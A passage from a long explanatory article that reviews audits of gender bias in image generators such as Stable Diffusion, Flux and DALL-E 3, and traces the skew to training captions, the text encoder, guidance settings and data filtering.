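| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 159 | 28 | 94 | 84 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 148 | 39 | 75 | 103 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 153 | 34 | 73 | 105 |

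All five models exaggerated the male majority in about four out of five male-majority jobs or more. In female-majority jobs they split. The two Flux models usually exaggerated the female majority, while the two Medium versions of Stable Diffusion usually shrank it. (Girrbach and colleagues write that all three Stable Diffusion models shrank it more often than not, but their own figures for 3.5 Large lean slightly the other way.)

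The count records only the direction of each change. A job that goes from 80% to 81% men counts the same as one that goes from 60% to 100%. A job in which women are 60% of workers and 5% of the pictures would count as having its bias "reduced", which is technically correct but misleading, because the pictures are more lopsided than the workforce. Individual jobs can also go against the trend. Women are about 40% of American dentists, but three of the five models drew them mostly as women.

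Girrbach and colleagues also tested ordinary activities and places, for which there are no labour statistics to use as a baseline. Women appeared in about 88% of pictures of baby care and 85% of pictures of crafts such as crochet, but in only 8% of pictures of people working on cars and 2% of pictures of football. Prompts about regular work produced 34% women, and prompts about making money 24%. Since these prompts name no profession, the stereotypes can't come from job titles alone.

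Contreras tested more companies but collected far fewer pictures. In July 2025, he gave each of 13 commercial models 75 prompts describing someone at work, and collected one picture per prompt. A third of the prompts named jobs that people associate with men, a third named jobs they associate with women, and a third named jobs they associate with neither. The table shows the share of men in the pictures for each group, with five of the models as examples.

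| | Female-typed jobs | Neutral jobs | Male-typed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 17.0% | 49.8% | 81.1% |
| All 13 models | 22.5% | 68.3% | 93.0% |
| Recraft V3 | 24% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 88% | 96% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 16% | 44% | 96% |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 4% | 40% | 96% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37.5% | 44% | 64% |

In male-typed jobs, the models together drew about 12 percentage points more men than the workforce has. Contreras writes that they drew about 5.6 points fewer men than the workforce has in female-typed jobs, but he seems to have reversed the sign, because his averages are 22.5% men for the models and 17.0% for the workforce. By these averages, the models overrepresented men in all three groups of jobs, with the largest gap, 18.5 points, in neutral jobs.

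Luccioni and colleagues' figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 show a similar pattern, with the largest shortfall of women in jobs between the male-dominated and female-dominated extremes. This is partly because a generator can overstate the share of men by at most five points in a job that is already 95% male. But if the models only exaggerated existing majorities, their images of an evenly split job would stay about even. They also tend to draw a man when nothing about the job strongly suggests a woman. Bloomberg's results for judges and doctors fit this description well, since women are a sizeable minority in both professions.

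Hardly any model separated men and women by job more completely than Gen-4. It drew one man in 25 pictures of female-typed jobs and one woman in 25 pictures of male-typed jobs. The overall share doesn't show this separation, because men made up 47% of all its pictures.

Nova Canvas came closest to equal treatment. Contreras found no statistically significant difference between its male-typed and female-typed jobs, which is encouraging but far from conclusive. The gap was 26.5 points (64% versus 37.5%), and with about 25 pictures in each group, the margin of error is about 27 points either way, so the real gap could be close to zero or larger than 50 points. Contreras suspects that Amazon rewrites prompts or filters the results, which an outsider can't check.

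### Whether newer versions are fairer

In September 2026, Gupta and Brown published the most direct comparison over time. They generated 8,000 pictures of 20 jobs with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and software labelled 76.4% of the people as men. They also measured how far each job was from an even split between men and women.

| Version | Men across all 20 jobs | Average distance from an even split |
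|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points |

By the first measure, XL was worse than its predecessors and 3 Medium was better than all of them. Gupta and Brown point out that people who keep using XL, a very popular version, don't benefit from the later improvement. By the second measure, 3 Medium only matched version 1.5. It drew many more women as teachers and social workers, but 98% of its pilots were men, compared with 80 to 88% in the earlier versions.

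These results depend on how accurately the people in the images were labeled by gender. Gupta and Brown's software classified 42% of the nurses from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium as men. Girrbach and colleagues tested the same model along with four others and found that, on average, about 96% of the people shown in nursing jobs were women. Even if the other four models had produced only women, 3 Medium's share of men could have been at most about 20%. The two audits used somewhat different job titles and wordings, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap between 20% and 42%.

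A more likely cause is the small picture size, which Gupta and Brown used for 3 Medium as well as XL. Girrbach and colleagues ran 3 Medium at twice the width and height, and their labelling program had classified 228 of 229 real photographs correctly. Gupta and Brown also let DeepFace return a label even when it couldn't find a face. Their hand check of 50 labels could easily have missed a tendency to mistake women for men. About three quarters of all the pictures were labelled "man", so the sample probably contained only about a dozen labelled "woman".

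Such a tendency would distort the results for some jobs much more than others. If the program mistook 40% of women for men and made no other errors, a model that drew only female nurses would appear to draw 40% men, while a model that drew 93% male engineers would appear to draw about 96%. Gupta and Brown's claim that men appear in 57.6% of the pictures of traditionally female jobs is therefore doubtful, but their results for engineers and programmers are much more reliable.

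The comparison between versions is also less reliable, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the 2.1 version used were built for small pictures, while XL and 3 Medium were built for larger ones. XL's four-point rise could come from badly drawn faces. The improvement in 3 Medium is a little more convincing because it appeared despite the same disadvantage.

### Conflicting results for DALL-E 3

Studies disagree most about DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) tested it through ChatGPT in March and April 2024, with the results labelled by hand, and found that 39 of 311 usable pictures showed women, about 13%. Hammad and Sowah used it through OpenAI's interface for programmers and got more women than men for 28 of 30 jobs. Women made up 78% of the chief executives and 82% of the surgeons. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found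 roughly equal numbers of women and men.

Labelling errors can't explain a difference between 13% and about 80%, and the time between the tests probably can't either. Hammad and Sowah ran their test while Google was still blocking Gemini from drawing people, a pause that began in February 2024, so the first two tests may have been only months apart. The likelier explanation is that the tests accessed the model in different ways. Hammad and Sowah used the programmers' interface, which always rewrote their prompts, often adding a gender, and ChatGPT may have handled the request differently. Leppälampi and colleagues suggest another cause: ChatGPT gave them one picture at a time, so it couldn't vary the people across a set of four.

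Any claim that DALL-E 3 favours men or women therefore needs to include the product and the month, as does any comparison between products. Leppälampi and colleagues ran the same list of occupations through Ideogram, a rival generator with a free version, and compared the results from both with Finnish employment statistics.

| Women's share of Finnish workers in the job | Women drawn by Ideogram | Women drawn by DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT |
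|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98% | 47% |
| 60–90% | 65% | 9% |
| 40–60% | 48% | 3% |
| 10–40% | 35% | 0% |
| Under 10% | 8% | 2% |

Ideogram's share of women fell inside the Finnish range in every group. An image generator can evidently match a real workforce quite well on average, whether or not its developers intended it to. Each group combines 15 to 20 occupations with at most four pictures of each, so the share for an individual occupation could still be far off.

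### How wording and baselines change the result

Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, left the job out of the prompt. He gave Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 four short descriptions, each followed by "photorealistic", and generated 400 pictures per description with each model. DeepFace labelled the 3,200 results. The percentages below are the share of men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
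|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The share of women in pictures from OpenAI's model ranged from almost none to nearly three quarters across phrases that most people would treat as synonyms. Google's model drew women almost every time. The software classified the people in about 96% of each model's pictures as white. Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier male bias, but he had no access to the model's training.

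Each figure is based on 400 pictures, so chance can move a share by at most five points either way, and labelling errors would have to be enormous to turn 6% men into 71%. The results show that not all current image models have a general tendency to draw men. They don't show how either model draws judges. A model that shows a woman for "a person" may still show a man for "a pilot", because the job title has its own associations.

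Klassert and colleagues tested that effect of job titles directly by comparing prompts such as "an accountant" with descriptions such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". The test covered 151 occupations, five models and 21,140 pictures. In every model, the descriptions, together with prompts for groups of workers, gave more balanced results than the bare titles. Part of the stereotype therefore seems to be attached to the job title itself.

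Klassert and colleagues also ran the prompts in German, where the usual dictionary form of a job title is grammatically masculine. With those titles, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground v2.5 generated images of men more than 80% of the time. Across all the German prompts, the researchers report less bias than in English for most job categories. But the German prompts also included explicitly feminine titles, such as "Buchhalterin" for a female accountant, which would explain some of the difference if those images are in the totals.

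Their ranking put DALL-E 3 first, with an average distance from an even split of 0.195 on a scale where 0.5 means that every picture shows the same gender. This score is also hard to interpret because each prompt produced only four pictures per model. If they calculated the score prompt by prompt, a generator that chose each person's gender at random with equal odds would get about 0.19, because four pictures would often split three to one or four to nil. In that case, DALL-E 3 might have been nearly as balanced as this test could measure.

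Unlike the American comparisons, this audit found no exaggeration relative to the workforce. Except for Playground v2.5, the models drew technical and engineering jobs as less male than German employment figures would predict. The different country may matter, but the method also affects the result. Klassert and colleagues had to match their 151 occupations to broad German employment sectors as best they could, so a model that draws too few female engineers and too many female laboratory assistants can look accurate for the sector as a whole. Girrbach and colleagues compared 365 separate occupations, which is a better test of exaggeration, though only for the United States.

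### Which products auditors have tested

The table lists the newest version of each major generator in these audits and what the auditors asked it to draw.

| Generator | Prompts | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Medium | 575 jobs, 200 pictures each | Girrbach and colleagues |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 151 jobs in several wordings, four pictures each | Klassert and colleagues |
| Emu (Meta) | 30 jobs, 50 pictures each | Hammad and Sowah |
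| GPT Image 1, Imagen 4, FLUX1.1 [pro], Nova Canvas, Gen-4, Grok 2, Recraft V3, Wan 2.2 | 75 jobs, one picture each | Contreras |
| GPT Image 1.5, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | "a person" and three similar phrases, 400 pictures each | Balestrio |
| Sora, early 2025 version | job titles and other short prompts, ten videos each | WIRED |

The best evidence concerns models that anyone can download and run thousands of times, and there is much less for the commercial products that most people use through a chatbot. In a second small test of GPT Image 1, Gupta and Brown generated 20 pictures for each of five jobs. They counted 80% of the programmers and 100% of the construction workers as men, compared with 97 to 100% for both jobs in the Stable Diffusion versions. With only 20 pictures, the 80% figure could be off by about 18 percentage points.

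The newest image models in the table are the two that Balestrio tested in January 2026, and none of these audits used either one to generate pictures of a judge, a doctor or a nurse. The audits also don't cover any image model released since then, any later version of Sora or any other company's video generator. Repeating Bloomberg's test, with 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs, would take 4,200 pictures per model, only about a thousand more than Balestrio generated in total.

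## How captions, the text encoder and sampling produce the skew

To find out why a model's pictures skew towards men or women, researchers have to compare them with the data the model learned from. Bloomberg compared pictures with the American workforce, so it could measure the skew but not find its cause. The early versions of Stable Diffusion are the best case to study because researchers can search the LAION captions and images used to train them. They have looked for the cause in the captions, the text encoder and the guidance setting.

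### The bias amplification paradox

A model built to imitate its data should draw women as engineers about as often as they appear in its training pictures of engineers. If it draws them less often, something in the process has made the skew worse. Seshadri and colleagues called this unexpected increase the bias amplification paradox and set out to explain it.

"The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation" compares gender in Stable Diffusion's pictures with gender in its training data for 62 occupations, from mechanic and CEO to dietitian and receptionist. Each occupation went into four prompts: a photo of the worker's face, a portrait photo, and photos of the worker smiling and at work. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 each generated 500 pictures per job and prompt, or 124,000 per version. The training pictures were a random sample of 500 per job from LAION, all with captions that named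 the job. CLIP labelled the gender in both sets. When seven people checked 200 of the pictures, 98% of CLIP's labels matched the majority view.

For each job and prompt they calculated amplification with the formula given earlier,

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training pictures. The average was 12.57 points for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5, so the model seemed to exaggerate its data considerably.

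Seshadri and colleagues use engineers to show what is wrong with that conclusion. In their example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those the model draws:

A = |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points

The 25% figure, however, combines pictures with two kinds of caption. Women appear in 40% of the pictures whose captions indicate the engineer's gender, but in only 10% of the rest. The prompt "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't indicate gender, so its results should be compared with the second group, which makes A 40 − 40, or zero. The model's pictures of engineers had the same proportion of women as the training pictures with captions like the prompt. The paradox's name alludes to Simpson's paradox in statistics, in which a pattern in combined data disappears within the separate groups.

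The full results are less neat than the example. Women were 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample, and only one of the eight combinations of prompt and model version produced about 10% women. With version 1.4, the share ranged from zero to 2.6%. Even against a baseline of 10%, that would leave 7 to 10 points of amplification, so gender words explain a good part of the amplification for engineers but not all of it.

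### Why captions mention the unexpected gender

People who write captions tend to mention what a reader wouldn't assume. One LAION caption begins "Portrait of smiling young female mechanic", but few people would write "male mechanic". Seshadri and colleagues found that captions indicated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. They counted names and pronouns as well as words such as "woman", so the 30% includes captions that just give the man's name.

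Across the 62 jobs, 59.5% of the captions indicated gender, and they tended to indicate women's gender more often in jobs where women were rarer. The correlation was moderate (−0.458), so there could be many exceptions.

Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample, so 1,000 such pictures would show 176 women and 824 men. If captions indicate gender at the rates above, they do so for about 120 of the women and 247 of the men. That leaves 56 women and 577 men in pictures whose captions don't indicate gender, and women are only 9% of that group. A model that learns these captions perfectly will associate most female mechanics with the word "female". When the prompt just says "a mechanic", it will draw about 9% women, which is about half their share of the training sample.

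Adding photographs of female mechanics to the training data would do little to reduce the skew in images generated from the prompt "mechanic" if every new caption said "female mechanic".

### Matching the captions to the prompts

Captions differ from test prompts in other ways too. LAION captions containing "president" include presidents of business associations, a cricket board and a basketball club, while for "a president" Stable Diffusion mostly generates leaders of countries, often the United States. Captions with "teacher" include percussion and guitar teachers, but the generated teachers stand in classrooms.

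A caption can also hint at gender without any gendered word, through clothes, places or activities. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches for natural-sounding prompts that push an image model toward one gender. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a prompt for a doctor with compassionate eyes and a warm smile produced a woman 85% of the time. Because the program searches for extreme cases, these shifts are larger than a typical change of wording would cause.

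To deal with such differences, Seshadri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar each caption was to the prompt, and kept the 500 most similar captions for each job. The closest matches for "president" were mostly official photographs of American presidents. They then combined this selection with removing captions that indicated gender. The table shows the remaining amplification in version 1.4, in percentage points.

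| Training captions used for comparison | Average of four prompts | "A photo of the face of" | "A portrait photo of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Captions that don't indicate gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| The 500 captions most like the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Both conditions together | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

The generated pictures are the same in every row. Only the comparison changes, and about two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears.

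Finally, they removed the mismatch altogether by using the training captions as prompts, with ten pictures for each caption. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, but most captions indicated a gender and the model followed the indication 98.41% of the time, which left little room for amplification. Captions that left gender open are a better test, and their average was 2.05 points. This is still very little, and suggests that when a prompt resembles the training captions, Stable Diffusion mostly reproduces the proportions it learned.

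Few people write prompts that read like alt text, so users still get unbalanced pictures, and a request for "a mechanic" still produces almost only men. But the experiment shifts much of the blame from the model's arithmetic to the way people describe photographs. Seshadri and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type.

### What the captions leave unexplained

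A third of the original amplification survives the matching, and it is unevenly spread. For the "face" and "smiling" prompts, the remainder was small enough to be chance. For the "portrait" and "at work" prompts it wasn't. The results for individual jobs are stranger still. These are the percentages of women in the unfiltered training sample and in version 1.4's pictures:

| Job | Training pictures | Face | Portrait | Smiling | At work |
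|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 23.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Technician | 31.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Attorney | 29.2 | 42.8 | 9.4 | 43.1 | 65.1 |
| Doctor | 40.8 | 33.7 | 3.8 | 14.6 | 57.6 |
| Surgeon | 30.2 | 82.5 | 15.6 | 67.6 | 82.5 |
| Supervisor | 65.2 | 18.3 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Nurse | 88.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Gender marking in captions can hardly explain the skew for technicians on its own. For it to reduce the share of women from 31% to less than 1%, captions would have to indicate the gender of nearly every female technician and of relatively few male ones. The word "portrait" sharply lowers the share of women among attorneys, doctors and surgeons, and nobody has established why.

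The average also leaves out some of the largest departures, because it excludes jobs whose majority gender changed. Supervisors, dentists, painters, authors and assistants did this with all four prompts in both versions. Women fell from 65% of the supervisors in the training sample to 18% or less in the output. That may be a mismatch between captions and prompts as well, but an average of 4.35 points can't reassure anyone about it. (The surgeons moved the other way under three prompts. Surgical masks may have confused the labelling software there.)

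The training baseline is approximate. The sample was drawn from all of LAION's English-language captions, but the developers finished training on a subset of images that a program had rated higher for visual appeal. If that subset had a different mix of men and women for some jobs, part of the unexplained gap would come from this filtering.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, supports the view that the data determines most of the pattern. The researchers used software to find and label the people in an earlier LAION collection of about 400 million pictures. Of the nearly 200 million outlines of people they kept, 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, with the rest mixed or unclear. For more than 2,600 words describing people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared women's share of the pictures captioned with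 the word to their share of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generated for it.

A straight line fitted to these pairs accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation in the output. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this, together with similar results for CLIP, by writing that the data linearly predicts 60–70% of gender bias. That figure describes how well the data predicts differences between words, not what share of the skew the data caused. If a model doubled every word's distance from an even split, a straight line would still fit perfectly. Girrbach and colleagues also counted every caption containing the word, including those like "female mechanic", so gender marking could account for some of the variation their line misses.

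### What the text encoder contributes

OpenAI has not published the training data of CLIP, the text encoder in early Stable Diffusion, so Seshadri and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining skew came from the encoder. Other researchers have tried to measure its contribution directly.

CLIP turns texts and pictures into lists of numbers called embeddings, and its training puts matching texts and pictures close together. A researcher can check whether the embedding of "CEO" is closer to pictures of men or of women. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for 80 occupations in *LightFair*. For each job, they measured how similar the neutral prompt was to the average picture of a man in the job and to that of a woman, and took the difference. They also generated 500 pictures per job, and jobs with larger differences tended to have a more lopsided gender split in their pictures.

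They then retuned the encoder so that the neutral prompt was about equally close to both averages, without changing the network that removes the noise. On a score where lower means more balanced, gender bias fell from 0.73 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 in version 2.1.

In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) measured gender bias from text alone. They encoded neutral sentences about 16 occupations, such as a doctor writing a report, along with versions that specified a male or a female doctor. They then scored how much closer each neutral sentence was to one version than to the other. To test whether the scores matched what a video generator produces, they had Open-Sora make 100 videos each of CEOs, doctors, nurses and teachers. The CEOs and doctors were mostly men and the nurses and teachers mostly women, as the scores predicted. Four jobs are a weak test,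 since random guesses would get all four directions right one time in 16.

Zhong and colleagues' attempt to correct the encoder is better evidence. They shifted CLIP's embedding of the prompt away from the gender it leaned toward, then measured the gender balance of the resulting videos on a scale where 0 is an even split and 0.216 means everyone has the same gender. By human labels, the score for CEOs fell from 0.216 to 0.045, or a split of about 78 to 22, and the score for nurses fell from 0.192 to 0.023, or about 71 to 29.

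Open-Sora also uses a second encoder, T5, which learned from text alone. Correcting T5 in the same way left the average score for CEOs and doctors at 0.122, almost exactly the same as without correction. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, but the published scores can't confirm that because the scale doesn't show which gender is in the majority.

In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues found a gender direction inside the text encoder without using any images. They fed the encoder short biographies of men and women in 28 professions and recorded how its internal numbers differed by gender within each profession. When they subtracted part of that difference while the encoder processed a neutral prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and XL produced more gender-balanced images.

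These experiments show that the encoder carries gender associations and that changing them changes the pictures. Zhong and colleagues call the encoder the primary source of the bias, but that doesn't follow, because a correction can work at a point where the problem didn't start. For example, adding "female" to half of all prompts for engineers would also balance the pictures, though it wouldn't show that the word "engineer" caused the skew.

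Han and colleagues' claim that the noise-removing network amplifies the encoder's bias is also hard to judge. They base it on six occupations, for which they found a larger gap between the sexes in the embeddings of finished pictures than in the embeddings of the prompts. But similarities between texts may not be on the same scale as similarities between pictures. And if 90% of the pictures for a neutral prompt show men, their average will be close to the average picture of a man, so the larger gap may reflect little more than the share of pictures that show men.

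The encoder is trained separately, but its associations probably come from the same kind of web data. Girrbach and colleagues tested 12 open versions of CLIP trained on the LAION collection they labelled. For the version they describe in most detail, the share of women in captioned pictures accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in the encoder's gender associations, depending on which photographs they used to measure them. OpenAI's CLIP had different training data, but Zhong and colleagues also trace its gender bias to socially imbalanced pictures and text. If so, Stable Diffusion learns the web's stereotypes both from LAION and through an encoder that another company trained.

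Rebalancing LAION's pictures would leave the associations in CLIP's text encoder unchanged, so the encoder is a separate place to intervene. Those associations might not matter much for common words, because the image network learns which pictures go with each embedding, even a biased one. For rare jobs and unusual phrases, it has few examples and probably relies more on the encoder. Researchers could test this by training the same image model on balanced and unbalanced pictures with the same encoder, or on the same pictures with two different encoders. None of these studies did so, presumably because training an image model is expensive.

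Corrections to the encoder also seem to work only for the prompts that researchers had in mind. Plitsis and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose text encoder other researchers had retuned for fairness. It drew 49% men for a standard set of human-written prompts, but their program found ordinary-sounding prompts that produced 76% men.

The corrections also suggest when gender is set during sampling. Han and colleagues switch to the retuned encoder only after the first quarter of the steps, while Zhong and colleagues apply their correction for at least the first half and then stop. Both approaches work, so the steps between a quarter and halfway through are probably important. Chakraborty and colleagues placed the point at which gender is set earlier, in the first 10 to 20% of steps for most of their models, but Han's results suggest that in Stable Diffusion 1.5 gender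 is still not settled after that.

### How guidance can magnify a small lean

The way the software draws the picture, called sampling, can change the share of women even when the training data and text encoder stay the same. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) varied only the sampling settings of several trained models, including Stable Diffusion, and found that some settings increased the bias and others reduced it.

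Researchers understand guidance best, the setting that exaggerates the difference between predictions made with the prompt and with an empty prompt. If w is the guidance setting minus 1, the earlier formula becomes

guided prediction = (1 + w) × with prompt − w × empty

The predicted noise is tied to the slope of a logarithm: removing it moves the picture toward more probable pictures. Adding and subtracting logarithms amounts to multiplying and dividing the probabilities themselves, so the software is in effect aiming for pictures in proportion to

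p(x|c)^(1+w) / p(x)^w

Here p(x|c) is the probability of picture x given prompt c, and p(x) is its probability with the empty prompt. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

p(x|c) × (p(x|c) / p(x))^w

Guidance raises or lowers an image's probability depending on whether the prompt makes that image more or less likely than it would be with no prompt. When the guidance weight w is zero, the second factor has no effect and the model samples from the distribution it learned. As w grows, the model increasingly favours features that distinguish images made with the prompt from images made without one.

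Suppose that pictures of engineers differ only in the engineer's gender, that without guidance 60% of them would show men, and that the empty prompt produces men and women equally. Stable Diffusion's usual setting of 7.5 means that w is 6.5. The equal shares for the empty prompt cancel out, and the ratio of men to women becomes

(0.6 / 0.4)^7.5 ≈ 20.9

That is about 95% men. A modest lean has turned into near-uniformity, although the model learned its data correctly and nobody changed the prompt.

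The result depends heavily on the empty prompt, which people tend to forget because users never see it. The table keeps the share of men at 60% for engineers and varies it for the empty prompt.

| Men drawn with the empty prompt | Men among the engineers at a setting of 7.5 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 8% |

If the empty prompt also produces 60% men, guidance doesn't change the gender split among the engineers. If it produces 70% men, guidance makes the engineers mostly female, because women were more common among the model's engineers before guidance than among the people it generates from an empty prompt.

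Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this mechanism under controlled conditions in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*. They trained a small model on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with the digits standing for jobs and the colours for genders. The share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. With guidance off, the model's shares were within about 2 percentage points of those in the data. The gap widened as guidance increased, and about two thirds of the change happened between the two lowest settings. At least in this simplified setting, guidance distorted proportions that the model had learned almost correctly.

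They also had Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 draw 33 occupations at five guidance settings each. In FLUX.2, the share of women shown in a job differed by 15.9 percentage points on average between the lowest and highest settings. They had American labour statistics for 25 of the jobs, and they tried each job in four wordings. The next table shows how the results changed from the lowest setting to the highest.

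| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Male-majority cases that became more male | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Average increase in those cases | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Female-majority cases that became more female | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average increase in those cases | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

Guidance exaggerated male majorities more than female ones, and Kim and colleagues trace this to the empty prompt. In both models, guidance raised the share of women only for jobs that started above about 60% women. This tipping point is, by the formula, the share of women the empty prompt produces. To test the explanation, they shifted the empty prompt's embedding toward "male". The tipping point fell from 61% to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 63% to 50% in FLUX.2, and the asymmetry shrank. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the suspected cause and saw the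 effect change.

A model that draws more women when given no prompt will draw fewer women when asked for engineers, because guidance steers the image away from what the model would draw without a prompt. Kim and colleagues suspect that developers unintentionally caused this by rebalancing the newer models' training in women's favour, but the companies haven't published the data needed to check. This mechanism may also help explain why, in the audit of 575 jobs, every model exaggerated male majorities more consistently than female ones.

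### Why the idealised case overstates the effect

If men made up 60% of the people shown in a job in the training data and 95% in the output, the amplification would be 35 percentage points. With matched captions, Seshadri and colleagues measured an average of 4.35 points in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their images presumably already include the full effect of guidance, since 7.5 is the model's usual guidance setting, so the idealised 60% to 95% example must exaggerate what happens in practice.

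The assumption that an empty prompt produces men and women equally often is probably wrong for this model. Kim and colleagues found that the tipping point in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative, was on the male side, which they think may reflect LAION. If the empty prompt produced men and women in the 42 to 35 ratio that Girrbach and colleagues counted in their LAION collection, the 95% would drop to about 86%. A slightly higher share of men would lower it much further.

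The software doesn't follow the formula exactly, either. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove that two standard methods of removing noise step by step don't produce the distribution the formula describes when they use guidance, even though the formula holds at each noise level separately. The formula is a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect but a poor guide to its size.

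Real pictures also differ in many ways besides gender. Guidance can make a picture of an engineer more typical by adding a hard hat or a set of plans, so gender is only one of the features that influence the result. If the women in a model's engineering pictures wear hard hats more often than the men do, stronger guidance could favour women.

Some of the discrepancy comes from how Seshadri and colleagues measure amplification. Many jobs are already heavily skewed in the training images whose captions resemble the prompts, and a job with 9% women can become at most 9 points more skewed. Their average also includes jobs that became more balanced, which offset some of the increases. Guidance could therefore have a sizeable effect on jobs that started out less skewed, even though the average is only 4.35 points. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with guidance switched off to measure how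 much of the remaining amplification it causes.

If most of the distortion appears at the lowest settings, as it did with the coloured digits, lowering the setting from 7.5 to 5 will restore little of the balance. Going much lower makes the pictures visibly worse. Changing the setting can also undo other corrections. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had adjusted to draw men and women more equally at 7.5. When they varied the setting between 2.5 and 12.5, the share of women in a typical job moved by 13 percentage points in one version and 19 in the other.

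## Data filters and hidden prompt changes in DALL-E 2 and Gemini

Captions, text encoders and guidance can skew a model's pictures without anyone intending it. Developers also make deliberate choices that change how many women a model draws, such as deleting part of the training data or adding words to users' prompts. OpenAI and Google have both reported that such choices had effects they didn't expect.

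### The filter that removed more women than men

Before training DALL-E 2 in 2022, OpenAI removed pictures with sexual content or graphic violence from its hundreds of millions of captioned images. It found them with classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. The developers set the classifiers to catch nearly every such picture, even if that meant removing many harmless ones, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures contained no sexual content or graphic violence.

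To see what the filters did, OpenAI used the same settings to train two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on all the data and the other on the filtered data. As intended, the filtered model produced less explicit and violent content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI didn't publish the counts. Still, this test is better evidence of what causes bias than a comparison of finished products, because the two models were designed to differ only in their training data.

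OpenAI suggested two explanations, and both could be true. The original pictures may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have wrongly flagged harmless pictures of women as sexual more often than harmless pictures of men. Most of the removed pictures were harmless, so such mistakes could have been common.

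OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. If a collection starts with 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, losses at those rates leave 86 and 94, so women make up

86 / (86 + 94) ≈ 48%

A fall from 50% to 48% is too small to explain why the female CEOs almost disappeared. Starting from a lower share doesn't explain it either. If women were, hypothetically, 30% of the CEOs in the original pictures, the same rates of removal would leave them at 28%. To cut their share from 30% to 5% by deletion alone, the filter would have had to remove nearly nine in ten of the female CEOs and only 6% of the male ones, which is hard to believe for photographs of executives.

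The losses were probably uneven. The 14% is an average over every caption containing "woman", and the losses may have been far higher for some kinds of picture. For instance, if the classifiers often misjudged posed studio portraits of women, they could have removed many business photographs. The count also excludes captions that give only a name and a job, which matter a great deal for a prompt like "a ceo".

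Guidance could then have widened the gap if the filter's losses were concentrated among female CEOs. It wouldn't enlarge a loss spread evenly over all pictures of women, because that loss would also change what the model draws for the empty prompt. If the filter kept female CEOs at 70% of the rate for male ones, and women in general at the rate OpenAI measured, the formula given earlier implies that, at a setting of 7.5, a model that drew 30% women before filtering would draw about 5% after it. The formula tends to overstate the effect, so this shows only that a moderate loss concentrated among CEOs could be enough. Counting the "ceo" pictures by gender before and after filtering would show whether such a loss took place.

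### How OpenAI reweighted the data

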